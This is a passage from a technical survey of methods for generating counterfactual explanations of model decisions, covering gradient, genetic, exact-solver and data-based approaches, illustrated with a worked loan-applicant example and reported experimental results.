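and det(K) is its determinant. For two counterfactuals with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s². It is 0 when they are identical and approaches 1 as they move apart. If the distance is the average scaled change per feature, "income 44" and "debt 3" have a determinant of 0.76, while "income 44" and "income 45" have 0.06.

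With three or more counterfactuals, a single duplicate pair makes the determinant 0, however different the others are. DECE instead measures diversity by the distances between pairs, so two duplicates and one very different case can still score well. The determinant also levels off, so moving already different counterfactuals further apart barely increases it.

Like GLOBE-CE, DiCE gives each category of a feature its own slot and ends by picking the category with the highest value. During the search, a slot can take any value between 0 and 1, and a heavy penalty makes the slots for one feature add up to 1. This avoids a separate run for every combination of categories, but the search can end on a mixture such as "0.6 married, 0.4 single", which also adds up to 1. Rounding this to "married" creates a case that the optimiser never tried, which is another reason to check validity at the end.

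Any change of category counts as a distance of 1. Mothilal and colleagues considered basing the distance on how common each category is, but a common category isn't necessarily easy to reach. A new degree, for example, takes years of work however many people have one.

**Sparsity.** The number of changed features jumps from one whole number to the next, so it doesn't suit gradient descent. Instead, after the search, DiCE takes the numerical features that changed only slightly and restores them to their original values one at a time, for as long as the decision holds. Suppose the search ends at an income of 42, a debt of 8 and 2.5 years in the job, which scores 3.35. Restoring the years lowers the score to 3.2, which keeps the decision, so that change was unnecessary. Restoring the debt as well would lower it to 2.8, which reverses the decision, so the debt change stays. This only works if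 the counterfactual scores some way above the threshold, which the margin in yloss helps to ensure.

DiCE starts from random cases and runs for at most 5,000 steps. Mothilal and colleagues tried various values before setting λ₁ to 0.5 and λ₂ to 1. They used the same weights for everyone because they thought it problematic to generate different people's explanations with different settings. Wachter's loop, by contrast, can end with a different λ for each person.

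#### Measuring a set of counterfactuals

Mothilal and colleagues also proposed formulas for judging a set of counterfactuals produced by any method. The table applies them to two possible answers for the loan applicant. Here d is the number of features.

| Property | Formula | Income 44; debt 3 | Income 44; income 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | number of different valid counterfactuals / k | 100% | 100% |
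| Proximity (numerical) | −(average distance from x) | −0.53 | −0.48 |
| Sparsity | 1 − (total number of changes) / (k · d) | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Diversity | average distance between pairs | 1.05 | 0.03 |
| Count diversity | average share of features that differ between pairs | 0.67 | 0.33 |

Higher values are better in every row. The second answer has the best proximity score, but it is hardly more useful than "income 44" alone. No method can maximise both proximity and diversity, so a designer has to decide how much proximity to give up to offer options that really differ.

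#### How well DiCE worked

The main experiment used four datasets, covering income, bail and two kinds of credit decision. For 500 test cases from each, Mothilal and colleagues requested k counterfactuals, with k between 1 and 10, for the predictions of neural networks with one hidden layer. They compared DiCE with a version that had no diversity term and with Wachter's method run from k random starting points.

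Nearly 100% of DiCE's counterfactuals were valid and different from each other, however many were requested. The other methods did well when asked for one, but produced more duplicates and failures as the number requested grew. Wachter and colleagues had suggested using the results from different starting points as a diverse set, but this often didn't work. On the bail data, most of the ten counterfactuals from random starting points were duplicates or invalid.

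For numerical features, DiCE's counterfactuals were up to eleven times as diverse as those of the other methods, but further from the original case. The validity measure counts duplicates as failures, which favours DiCE because it is the only one of these methods with a term for avoiding them. Diversity and the avoidance of duplicates matter little to a person who wants a single counterfactual.

Diversity also made little difference in a second test, which measured how well someone could guess the model's other decisions from the counterfactuals. A simple program stood in for the person and gave each new case the same decision as the most similar example it had seen, either the original case or a counterfactual. On the income data, with four counterfactuals and new cases close to the original, DiCE scored 0.44 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both false alarms and misses. LIME,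 a popular feature-importance method, scored 0.19. But sets of counterfactuals made without a diversity term generally did about as well as DiCE's.

The individual examples are less impressive than the averages. One counterfactual for a high income changed a 22-year-old single woman with a high-school education into a 65-year-old married man with a master's degree. Mothilal and colleagues expect users to prevent such counterfactuals by holding constant the features that cannot change.

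### Growing spheres: searching without gradients

Gradient methods need a model whose output changes smoothly. A decision tree's output is flat almost everywhere and jumps at a few values, so its gradient is usually zero and gives the search no direction. A bank may also provide access only to the model's decisions, not its gradients.

Laugel and colleagues' algorithm, Growing Spheres, needs only the case and a way to query the model. It works as follows:

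1. Sample random points in a small ball around the case.
2. If any of them gets the other decision, halve the radius and sample again, until none does.
3. Sample in wider and wider shells until a point gets the other decision, and keep the closest such point.
4. Restore the smallest change to its original value, then the next smallest, and so on. Stop when the old decision comes back, and return the last version that worked.

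The first three steps reduce the L2 distance and the fourth reduces the number of changes. Laugel and colleagues handle the two separately because their combined cost function is hard to minimise directly.

They tested the algorithm on a random forest that predicts from 58 features whether a news article will get more than 1,400 shares. For one article predicted to be unpopular, the explanation changed only two features: the shares of the articles it linked to and the shares of its keywords.

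The fourth step would help the loan applicant much less. The closest approved point is the L2 solution, which changes income, debt and years and lies exactly on the threshold. Undoing any one of these changes would bring back the refusal, even though a larger change in income alone would be enough for approval. The step works best when the random sampling has changed many features that barely affect the model's prediction, as it probably had for the news article.

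Growing Spheres can also miss the closest counterfactual. Laugel and colleagues sampled 10,000 points per shell, which would cover the space well with three features but leaves most directions unexplored with 58 features. The algorithm uses no data, so it can't ensure that its results are realistic. Laugel and colleagues accept this because they aim to explain the classifier, even if the generated case is absurd.

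### Genetic search: MOC and GeCo

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate cases. In each round, it alters some of them at random (mutation), combines features from different candidates (crossover) and keeps the best for the next round. It needs no gradient and handles categorical features easily.

**MOC**, short for Multi-Objective Counterfactuals, avoids choosing weights in advance. Dandl, Molnar and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Objective Counterfactual Explanations*, score each candidate separately on four objectives, all of which should be low:

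- the distance between its prediction and the desired range
- its Gower distance from the original case
- the number of changed features
- its Gower distance from the nearest real case

One candidate *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. MOC returns the Pareto set, which contains every candidate that no other dominates, and the user can weigh the objectives afterwards.

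For MOC, Dandl and colleagues adapted a standard genetic algorithm in several ways. In the initial candidates, the features that most affect the model's prediction for this case are the most likely to be changed. Mutation can draw values that fit the candidate's other features, so it produces fewer odd combinations. The algorithm randomly resets some features to their original values to limit the number of changes. It also favours candidates whose features differ from those of other candidates, even if their scores on the objectives are similar.

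In one example, a model gave a 22-year-old woman a 41% chance of being a good credit risk for a loan of 5,951 over 48 months. MOC found 136 counterfactuals, but only 82 of them reached the desired 50%. MOC can keep a candidate that misses the target because it is closer to the original case, so users have to filter the set by validity. All 82 changed the duration and 86% changed the amount, and none increased either. A single counterfactual would not have shown this consistent pattern of shorter loans.

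A Pareto set can also leave out useful options. "Income 44" and "debt 3" each change one feature, but the income change is smaller on the scaled distance. If both are equally close to real cases, "income 44" dominates and MOC drops "debt 3", although an applicant with savings might prefer to reduce their debt.

The fourth objective doesn't guarantee realism either. For one woman in a diabetes dataset, two of the six counterfactuals that Dandl and colleagues printed lowered her blood glucose from 120 to about 3, which nobody could survive. This is probably because the dataset records missing glucose readings as 0, so a value of 3 is close to some patients' recorded values.

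In a benchmark on ten datasets, MOC's counterfactuals dominated all of DiCE's, but the benchmark used MOC's own four objectives, and DiCE's loss omits two of them. Dandl and colleagues leave open how a user should choose from MOC's set. *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025) instead ranks the objectives by priority, so that a less important one matters only when candidates are tied on those above it. This makes choosing easier, but someone again has to set the priorities before seeing the options.

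*GeCo* (Schleich and Zhang, 2021) is designed to run fast and change few features, and it combines all its criteria into one score. It starts from the original case and first tries changing one feature, or one group of linked features, at a time. Each later mutation changes one more group. Crossover takes the best candidates that change different sets of features and merges their changes.

The distance is a weighted mix of the number of changes, the average change and the largest change, and always lies between 0 and 1. If M(x′) is the model's probability of the desired outcome, the score, which should be low, is

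- dist(x, x′) if M(x′) > 0.5
- dist(x, x′) + 1 + (1 − M(x′)) otherwise.

The added 1 puts every valid candidate ahead of every invalid one, so, unlike with Wachter's loss, no choice of weights can make GeCo rank a close but invalid case above a valid one. Among the invalid candidates, the last part favours those closer to approval. If the model returns only yes or no, that part is the same for all of them and doesn't help rank them.

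GeCo users can add rules such as "age can only increase" or "if education rises, age must rise by more than 4 years". They can also group features such as education and income, and GeCo then uses only combinations of values that occur in the data. The search stops when the best five candidates are all valid and no new candidate has displaced any of them.

Schleich and Zhang tested GeCo on two datasets, one on credit and one on income, using 5,000 unfavourable decisions by a decision tree from each. GeCo always found a counterfactual, in under 0.3 seconds on average. On the credit data it changed an average of 1.27 features, while MACE, a slower method based on a logic solver, changed 3.39.

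They also built artificial classifiers for which they knew the best counterfactual, which in some cases changed as many as 12 features. GeCo always found a valid counterfactual whose distance was close to the best possible. This is stronger evidence than beating other methods, since those may all be far from the best answer.

GeCo also made far fewer changes than a program that Schleich and Zhang call DiCE, which changed 5.3 features on average. But they describe that program as generating counterfactuals in one pass through a neural network, so the result is weak evidence about the gradient method described above.

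### How to recognise a failed search

A poor search can still return a valid counterfactual, so checking the model's decision isn't enough to detect a poor search. The easiest sign to check for is unnecessary changes. For one person in the income data, GeCo changed only capital gains, to 4,787. A simple greedy search, which repeatedly picked a random feature and applied the best of five sampled values, raised capital gains to 7,688 and also added a capital loss of 1,380. Restoring each changed feature in turn and querying the model again shows whether that change was needed, and takes one query per feature. A counterfactual that passes this test may still change more features than necessary, as the L2 solution for the loan shows.

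Different answers from repeated runs are another sign of a failed search. With Wachter's loss and a linear model such as the bank's, every starting point leads to the same lowest loss. A neural network's loss can have many dips, and gradient descent may settle in a shallow one. Genetic and sampling methods also depend on random draws. If several runs give very different distances, those with the larger distances failed to find the closest counterfactual. If the distances are similar but the features differ, the person may have several good options.

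Sensitivity to the weights is harder to spot, because repeated runs with the same settings will produce the same explanation. Varying the weights as well can reveal it. If a slightly different penalty on the number of changes turns "earn more" into "earn more and stay longer in your job", the explanation reflects the designer's choice of penalty as much as the model.

A heuristic search sometimes returns no counterfactual. In Schleich and Zhang's tests, the greedy search failed for 1.5% of cases in the income data and 2.4% in the credit data. Two methods that relied on real cases failed for 2.1% in the income data, because no favourable case in the database met the constraints. GeCo found a counterfactual for all of these people, so an empty result from a heuristic doesn't mean the person can't change the decision. Proving that no counterfactual exists requires an exact solver.

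## Finding the closest counterfactual exactly

Suppose the refused loan applicant can earn at most 8 more. A heuristic search might return "repay 7 of debt", at a scaled distance of 1.75, but the applicant can't tell whether an easier change would also work. An exact solver returns "earn 8 more and stay in the job for two more years", at a distance of 1.47, and proves that the bank would refuse every closer case. An applicant who can't manage a distance of more than 1.4 then knows that no change within that limit will work.

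The loan model is simple enough to prove this by hand. Each scaled unit of change adds 1.0 points for income, 0.9 for years in the job and 0.8 for debt. The applicant needs 1.4 points and should get as many as possible from income, which can add 0.8 points at a distance of 0.8, up to its cap. The other 0.6 points add a distance of 0.67 if they come from years in the job, or 0.75 if they come from debt. The minimum distance is therefore 0.8 + 0.67 = 1.47, though the proof holds only for the chosen distance measure and limits.

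### Trying every combination

Brute force is the simplest exact method. If a case has m features, and the program may change s of them to any of r values each, it has to check about

(m choose s) · rˢ

combinations. With 20 features and 20 values each, changing three at a time gives the nine million combinations mentioned earlier. Changing all 20 gives about 10²⁶, which would take more than three trillion years at a million queries per second.

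Limiting the search to three changes makes it feasible, but the result then proves nothing about counterfactuals with more than three changes. It also proves nothing about values between the steps of the grid. If the program tries incomes only in steps of 5, the closest counterfactual it can find for the applicant is an income 5 higher and three more years in the job, at a distance of 1.50.

### Integer programming for linear models

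An integer program minimises a quantity subject to constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. Solvers avoid checking every combination by calculating lower bounds. Suppose the solver has already found "income +8, debt −3", at a distance of 1.55. If income stays the same, the 1.4 points require a distance of at least 1.4 / 0.9 = 1.56, so the solver can discard every case with an unchanged income without checking them individually.

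Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, use this approach to find out whether a person can change a decision at all. For each feature j that the person can change, they list the possible changes aⱼₖ and the cost cⱼₖ of each. A variable vⱼₖ is 1 if the person makes that change and 0 otherwise. The program minimises

Σ cⱼₖ vⱼₖ, subject to Σ wⱼ aⱼₖ vⱼₖ ≥ the missing points

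where wⱼ is the feature's weight in the model, and at most one change per feature is allowed. Because the costs are in a list, they can follow any pattern. Each further rise in income can cost more than the last, for example.

In their credit experiments, the solver took under 0.1 seconds to return either an optimal action or a proof that none exists. Suppose our applicant can repay at most 2 and needs the loan now, so more years in the job won't help. They can gain at most 0.8 points from income and 0.4 from debt. That total of 1.2 is less than the 1.4 they need, so they cannot get the loan under the bank's model.

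This kind of proof can be wrong if the limits given to the solver are too tight, for example if the bank underestimates how much people can repay. Ustun and colleagues recommend generous limits, since unrealistic advice will then have a very high cost. They also warn against solving a linear approximation of a more complex model. This may find useful changes, but a proof that none exist would apply only to the approximation.

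*Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (Russell, 2019) handles features that can hold either a number or a code. In a dataset from the credit-scoring company FICO, the months since a customer's last missed payment can be a number such as 7, or a code such as −7 for "condition not met" or −9 for "no record". Going from −7 to −8 changes the category, so it shouldn't be treated as a small change like going from 7 months to 8. Russell gives the number and each code a separate variable and adds constraints that allow exactly one to be in use. This replaces Wachter and colleagues' method of running the search once per combination of categories, which Russell estimates would take about four million runs on this dataset.

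To get several counterfactuals, Russell's program forbids the changes it has just used and solves again. If a new prohibition leaves no solution, the program drops it, and it stops when a counterfactual repeats. On the law school data, this revealed something that Wachter and colleagues' single counterfactuals had missed. For two white students with above-average predictions, one of the alternatives changed only their race, and the prediction fell below average. (Russell used a logistic regression instead of a neural network, so the two models may differ in how much they rely on race.)

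Each counterfactual is the closest one that the current prohibitions allow, but the later ones can be absurd. One for a FICO customer changed 13 features and required the oldest account to be 803 months old instead of 88, which would mean waiting about 60 years.

### MACE: narrowing the distance with a logic solver

Karimi, Barthe and colleagues (2019), in *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions*, introduced MACE, which also handles decision trees, random forests and small neural networks. It works as follows:

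1. Translate the model into a logical formula. A path through a decision tree becomes "if income > 40 and debt ≤ 8, then approve". A common type of neuron, the ReLU, outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise, which is also an either-or statement.
2. Add formulas for the desired decision, for any limits on the features and for "the distance is at most δ".
3. Ask a satisfiability solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true, whether any case fits.
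4. If one does, lower δ. If none does, raise it. Each time, try the middle of the remaining range.

MACE scales distances to between 0 and 1, but the search works the same way on the scale used in the loan example. "Repay 7 of debt" is a valid counterfactual at a distance of 1.75, so the minimum distance must be between 0 and 2.

| δ | Does an approved case exist within δ? | Range left for the minimum |
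|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | 1 to 2 |
| 1.5 | yes | 1 to 1.5 |
| 1.25 | no | 1.25 to 1.5 |
| 1.375 | no | 1.375 to 1.5 |
| 1.4375 | no | 1.4375 to 1.5 |
| 1.46875 | yes | 1.4375 to 1.46875 |

Every "no" proves that no counterfactual exists within the tested distance, so the lower end of the range is a guaranteed minimum distance even if the search stops early. Because each question halves the range, ten are enough to narrow a range of 0 to 1 to a tolerance of 0.001, though each question can take the solver a long time.

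Even a small tolerance can let MACE return a counterfactual much farther away than the closest one. In a test with a random forest on credit data, Karimi and colleagues compared MACE's counterfactuals with the nearest real cases that had the other decision. MACE's were on average 39% as far away with a tolerance of 0.001, and 3% as far away with a tolerance of 0.00001. The best distances were probably so small that an error of 0.001 was large in comparison.

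Optimal distances also help in auditing a model, because a poor search can't distort them. For a random forest trained on income data, the nearest counterfactual changed the person's age in 20.4% of cases. When Karimi and colleagues ruled out changes in age, the distance to the nearest counterfactual doubled on average for those people. Both searches came within 0.00001 of the optimum, so the increase reflects how much the model relies on age.

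Despite the paper's title, the method needs the model's trees or weights, not just its outputs, to write the formula. A bank could therefore run it on its own model, but an outside auditor with only query access could not.

### Exact search in tree ensembles

A random forest or boosted ensemble adds up the votes of many decision trees. Its output changes only where some tree has a split. If the trees split income only at 35 and 40, and debt only at 6 and 8, each feature has three intervals, which makes nine regions. All cases in a region get the same decision, so checking the point in each region nearest to the original case would find the closest counterfactual exactly.

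This becomes impractical for realistic ensembles. A hundred trees of depth 5 can contain 3,100 splits, which would create about 10²⁵ regions if spread evenly over ten features.

*Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles* (Parmentier and Vidal, 2021) introduces OCEAN, which uses integer programming to search these regions without listing them. For each level of each tree, a yes/no variable records whether the case goes left or right. Further constraints ensure that a single set of feature values fits all these turns, since a case can't have an income below 35 in one tree and above 40 in another. A final constraint requires the desired class to win the vote. Earlier integer programs were much larger because they used a yes/no variable for every leaf and every possible feature level.

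On eight datasets, with forests of 100 trees, OCEAN took about 0.5 to 3 seconds per counterfactual on average. MACE exceeded the 15-minute limit on four of the datasets. Parmentier and Vidal also tested feature tweaking, a 2017 heuristic that looks for alternative paths through individual trees. Depending on the dataset, its counterfactuals were 1.4 to 31.7 times as far from the original input as the closest one, and on two datasets it found none. This is only one heuristic, but it shows that a valid counterfactual can be much farther away than necessary.

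The closest counterfactual isn't always a sensible one, though. A forest's predictions are fairly arbitrary where it has little data, and an exact solver will find any such region nearby. On the credit card data, an outlier test flagged all of OCEAN's optimal counterfactuals. When Parmentier and Vidal added the test as a constraint, it flagged none of them, but the average distance rose from 0.03 to 0.56.

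*Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine and colleagues, 2026) introduced CPCF, which uses constraint programming. It records only which interval each number falls in, and the solver keeps removing intervals that conflict with the other constraints. On forests whose trees give each class a score, CPCF's median times ranged from 1.4 to 11.6 seconds across ten datasets, against 5.8 to 61.9 for OCEAN. Much of the difference came from setting up the problem, and the two took similar times to solve it after that. When each tree instead cast one whole vote, a third approach, MaxSAT, which is based on satisfiability, was usually fastest.

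CPCF and OCEAN can also stop early and report the best counterfactual found so far, with a lower bound on the smallest possible distance. If the best distance found is 1.55 and the bound is 1.45, the applicant knows this counterfactual is at most 7% farther away than the closest one.

### Which models make the problem hard

A problem is considered easy if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, that is, in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. NP is the class of yes/no problems for which a "yes" is easy to check given a solution. MACE's problem of deciding whether a counterfactual exists within a distance δ is a typical example. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP.

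*On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) collects the known results, nearly all of which assume yes/no features.

| Model | Finding one counterfactual |
|---|---|
| Single decision tree | Polynomial |
| Perceptron (a linear model with a threshold) | Polynomial |
| Monotonic classifier (raising a feature never hurts) | Polynomial |
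| k-nearest neighbours, continuous features | Polynomial with L2 distance, NP-complete with L1 |
| k-nearest neighbours, yes/no features | NP-complete |
| Neural network with ReLU neurons | NP-complete |
| Graph neural network | NP-complete |
| Ensemble of decision trees | NP-hard |
| Ensemble of perceptrons | NP-complete |

Finding the closest counterfactual is easy for a single decision tree, because a program can find the nearest point in each leaf that gives the desired outcome and keep the closest. For an ensemble, the program has to choose a leaf from every tree, and each choice limits the others. Extra requirements can also make the problem hard for a simple model. For a perceptron, it becomes NP-complete if the counterfactual must also be classified as plausible by a neural network.

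For monotonic classifiers, one fast method sets every feature to its best value, then returns features to their original values one at a time for as long as the approval holds. Undoing any of the remaining changes would lose the approval, but the method may not find the fewest changes. Suppose a bank approves anyone who has a guarantor, or who has both savings and a permanent job, and an applicant has none of these. If the method removes the guarantor first, it ends with savings and a job, although a guarantor alone would have been enough.

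Checking an answer can be hard too. Amgoud and Cooper show that, for a classifier written as a logical formula with yes/no features, checking that a counterfactual changes the decision is quick. Checking that no closer one exists is co-NP-complete, though a "no" answer is easy to verify because a single closer case refutes the claim.

### When even an approximation is hard

Artelt and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, for some models no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a result within twice the optimum, which would often be good enough, or even within a factor of 2 to the power of any chosen polynomial in the model's size. Their theorems cover neural networks with one hidden layer, sums of decision trees and k-nearest-neighbour models. They assume yes/no inputs, a numerical output and Wachter and colleagues' loss, which is the squared difference between the output and the target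 plus a penalty for changing the input.

The proofs start from 3-SAT, the standard NP-complete problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions. Artelt and colleagues build a model that outputs 0 if its inputs satisfy every condition and at least a large number M otherwise, and then request an output of 0. Suppose there are 20 inputs and M is 200. If a solution exists, the best loss is at most 20, because at most 20 inputs can change, while inputs that violate any condition have a loss of at least 200² = 40,000. An algorithm that guaranteed a loss within 1,000 times the optimum would therefore have to solve 3-SAT.

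In this construction, the hard part is reaching the target at all. A bank rarely has that problem, because it can look up a customer it has already approved. An older result that Artelt and colleagues cite is closer to the bank's situation, because it concerns distance. For ReLU networks with n neurons and L1 distance, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a counterfactual whose distance is within a factor much below the natural logarithm of n of the minimum, again unless P = NP.

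### What hardness means in practice

If P = NP, these results would not rule out a polynomial-time algorithm. Most experts expect that P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it. Some hardness results elsewhere in computer science rest on a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which 3-SAT takes exponential time. An AI system at OpenAI refuted that hypothesis in October 2026, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science*. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow discusses the machine-checked proof in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Any bound on counterfactual search that relies on the hypothesis is therefore unsupported, but NP-hardness doesn't depend on it.

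NP-hardness also describes the worst case, and a bank's model may be much easier to search than that. Khouna and colleagues ran 2,500 searches for each of three types of tree ensemble, and CPCF and OCEAN each proved their answers optimal within 15 minutes in more than 99% of the searches. For ensembles of this size, a designer can try an exact solver with a time limit.

The neural networks in the MACE experiments had only 20 hidden neurons, and Karimi and colleagues left larger models to future work. With a large network, a designer will usually have to use a heuristic without knowing how far its counterfactuals are from the best ones. The hardness theorems for yes/no inputs don't show how well gradient methods can do on continuous features, a question Artelt and colleagues describe as largely unexplored. They think a reasonable counterfactual is often good enough, but an application that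 needs the closest one may have to use a different type of model.

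## Building counterfactuals from real cases and decision trees

Exogenous explainers, such as optimisers and exact solvers, generate synthetic cases, some of which are absurd. *A Few Good Counterfactuals* (Smyth and Keane, 2021) gives the example of a house that would sell for more if it had 2.32 bedrooms. An endogenous explainer instead uses the bank's records of people it approved. It returns one of these records as the counterfactual, or copies some of its values into the refused applicant's case, so every value comes from a real person.

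This guarantee depends on the quality of the data. An endogenous explainer would not have suggested a blood glucose of 3 for a diabetes patient, as MOC did, but it could have suggested 0, which the diabetes dataset appears to use for missing readings.

### The nearest approved customer

The simplest endogenous explainer measures the distance from the applicant to every approved customer and returns the closest one, known as the nearest unlike neighbour. Suppose the closest approved customer to the refused applicant (income 30, debt 10, 2 years in the job) has an income of 40, a debt of 6 and 3 years in the job. This customer scores 4.0 − 1.2 + 0.9 = 3.7, which is 0.7 above the threshold of 3. The method works with any model, takes one pass through the data and returns a customer as long as the model has approved at least one.

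The drawback is that the neighbour can be farther from the applicant than necessary. Here it differs in all three features, at a scaled distance of 2.33, while raising income alone would require a distance of only 1.40. The bank has no customer who matches the applicant in everything except income. The problem gets worse with more features, fewer approved customers, or features that can't change. If the neighbour is ten years younger, the explainer can replace the neighbour's age with the applicant's, but it then has to query the model again, because the approval may have depended on age.

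Returning a whole record also shows the applicant what another customer earns and owes. In a small town, that could be enough to identify that customer.

### Reusing the difference between two other people

Keane and Smyth (2020), in *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them*, call a counterfactual good if it changes at most two features. They illustrate this with an app that predicts whether someone is over the alcohol limit for driving. An 80 kg man has drunk six units in an hour on an empty stomach and is over the limit. A good counterfactual changes only the drinking time, to an hour and a half. A bad one changes four features, describing a woman of the same weight who drank 6.5 units over three hours after a full meal.

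They searched 20 widely used datasets for good counterfactuals, meaning pairs of cases from different classes that differ in only one or two features. In nearly every dataset, fewer than 1% of the pairs qualified. This figure understates how many cases have a good counterfactual, since a case needs only one good partner among thousands, and the comparison counted even tiny differences between numbers as changes. With a small tolerance, just over 20% of the cases in a dataset about abalone had a good counterfactual, but only 4% did in one about liver disorders.

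Keane and Smyth's solution is to borrow a difference from two other people. They collect all the pairs of cases that have different outcomes and differ in at most two features. To explain a new refusal, the program

1. finds the pair whose refused member is most like the applicant,
2. copies the features on which the pair differs from the approved member into the applicant's case, and
3. queries the model. If it still refuses, the program tries the values of other approved customers for the same features, starting with those most like the approved member.

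Suppose the best pair for the loan applicant is a refused customer with an income of 34, a debt of 12 and 5 years in the job, and an approved customer who is identical except for a debt of 5. With a debt of 5, the applicant scores only 2.6, which is too low for approval, because the applicant has a lower income and fewer years in the job than these two customers. The next approved customer has a debt of 2, which would give the applicant a score of 3.2. The advice is therefore to reduce the debt to 2, although reducing it to 3 would have been enough.

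On five datasets, only about 11% of cases had a good counterfactual in the data. Copying from the best pair raised this to just over 40%, and trying other customers' values raised it to almost 94%. Smyth and Keane later extended the method to use many pairs for each case, which also produces several different counterfactuals to choose from. Across ten datasets, this nearly doubled the share of cases explained, on average, so the original method must have explained far fewer than 94% of the cases in those tests. The tests used a stricter check of validity and capped the number of pairs. The method's success depends on how many suitable pairs the data contain.

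The limit of two features comes from psychological research on how people learn categories. Keane and Smyth had not tested this limit on people reading explanations.

### NICE: copying one feature at a time

*NICE* (Brughmans, Leyman and Martens, 2022) starts from the nearest unlike neighbour that the model classified correctly, such as an approved customer who did repay. It tries copying each differing feature into the applicant's case, keeps the best change and repeats until the decision changes.

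| Round | Values copied | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | **income 40** | 2.6 |
| 1 | debt 6 | 2.4 |
| 1 | years 3 | 1.9 |
| 2 | **income 40, debt 6** | 3.4 |
| 2 | income 40, years 3 | 2.9 |

NICE stops after the second round because the applicant passes without the third change. The advice is "income 40 and debt 6", at a distance of 2.00. A debt of 8 would have been enough with that income, but NICE only copies the neighbour's values.

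If copying only some of the neighbour's values is not enough, NICE copies them all and returns the neighbour itself, which the model is known to approve. NICE is therefore guaranteed to find a counterfactual, unless the user forbids changes to some features.

"Best" in the table means the largest rise in the score, which tends to keep the number of changes low. A second version of NICE picks the largest rise per unit of distance, and a third also favours cases that resemble the training data, as judged by a neural network. The second version does worse on the loan. After copying the income, it copies the extra year in the job, which adds 0.3 points at a distance of 0.33, rather than the lower debt, which adds 0.8 points at a distance of 1.00. The applicant is still 0.1 points short, so NICE copies the debt as well and returns the complete neighbour. Brughmans and colleagues found that the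 two versions often give the same explanation, but neither undoes a copy that turns out to be unnecessary.

In one of their examples, a model predicts that a 52-year-old saleswoman earns less than $50,000 a year. Her nearest unlike neighbour is 54, works 50 hours a week instead of 60 and has capital gains of $5,178 instead of none. The first two versions copy only the capital gains. The third also copies the age, probably because people with large capital gains tend to be older.

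Combining features from two real people can produce an implausible person. If a 25-year-old's nearest approved customer is a 67-year-old pensioner, copying only the employment status produces a 25-year-old pensioner. Brughmans and colleagues acknowledge that a hybrid can fit the data less well than either of the cases it came from. Hybrids also depend more on the model being explained. When that model was a neural network, 94% of the complete neighbours were also valid for a random forest trained on the same data, compared with 68% of the hybrids from the first version.

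### FACE: a path through real cases

A counterfactual can describe a perfectly ordinary person and still be out of the applicant's reach. Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019), in *FACE*, give the example of telling low-skilled mortgage applicants to double their salary, which may be hard without gaining skills first. FACE looks for a chain of real cases that leads from the applicant to an approved customer in small steps:

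1. Link every two cases that are within a chosen distance of each other.
2. Remove links that would require an impossible change, such as becoming younger.
3. Give each link a cost, which is its length multiplied by a weight that is higher where there are fewer data. In the experiments, the weight was −log(density), with the density measured halfway along the link.
4. Choose as possible destinations the approved cases about which the model is confident and which lie where data are dense.
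5. Find the cheapest route to any of them with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths.

For example, a direct link of length 2 through a region with a density of 0.1 has a weight of 2 × 2.30 = 4.6. A detour of two links, each 1.2 long, through regions with a density of 0.5 has a total weight of 2.4 × 0.69 = 1.7. FACE takes the detour, even though it is longer.

The result depends heavily on which cases are linked. On an artificial dataset, Poyiadzi and colleagues found no path when they linked each case to at most 2 neighbours within a distance of 0.25. They got a good counterfactual when they allowed up to 4 neighbours within 0.35, but a bad one when they allowed up to 10 within 0.80. They suggest starting with strict settings and relaxing them until a path appears. In their only other test, they turned images of a handwritten 0 into an 8 through a series of intermediate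 images.

Neither test shows that people can follow such a path, because the cases along it are different people, usually recorded once each. A bank may have customers at every income between 30 and 40 without any of them having moved from 30 to 40. Poyiadzi and colleagues left comparing these paths with real changes to future work.

FACE also needs a lot of memory, because a common implementation stores a number for every pair of cases. With 50,000 customers, that is 2.5 billion numbers. The experiments in *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) therefore used only a sample of the data, which leaves fewer cases to build paths from. *Counterfactual Explanations via Locally-guided Sequential Algorithmic Recourse* (Small, Clark and colleagues, 2023) instead builds the path using only the data needed at each step, which also exposes fewer people's records.

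*FACEGroup* (Fragkathoulas et al., 2024) extends the graph to advice for groups. The paper also uses the graph to check counterfactuals from AReS, the rule-based global method. On income data, with all of FACEGroup's constraints applied, only 16% of the AReS counterfactuals had a permitted link to at least one real case. All of FACEGroup's counterfactuals did, but the method builds them from the same graph.

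### Reading counterfactuals off a decision tree

In a decision tree, every path to an approval is a list of conditions, so an explainer can find a counterfactual just by comparing these lists with the applicant's case. For other models, it can do the same with a *surrogate*, a tree trained to imitate the model.

Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018), in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, introduced LORE, which trains a small surrogate for each case. In their example, a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800 has been refused a loan, and the tree has four paths to approval:

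| Path to approval | Conditions the clerk fails |
|---|---|
| 25 or younger, clerk, income above 900 | 1 |
| 18 to 25, other job | 1 |
| Over 25, other job, income up to 1,500 | 2 |
| Over 25, income above 1,500 | 2 |

LORE returns the first two paths as counterfactual rules because they require the fewest changes. A rule such as "income above 900" gives the clerk a range instead of a single target. If the user wants a specific case, LORE picks the closest value that satisfies the rule, here an income just above 900. This counterfactual is exogenous because it doesn't have to match a real customer. An explainer could produce an endogenous one by choosing a real customer who satisfies the rule.

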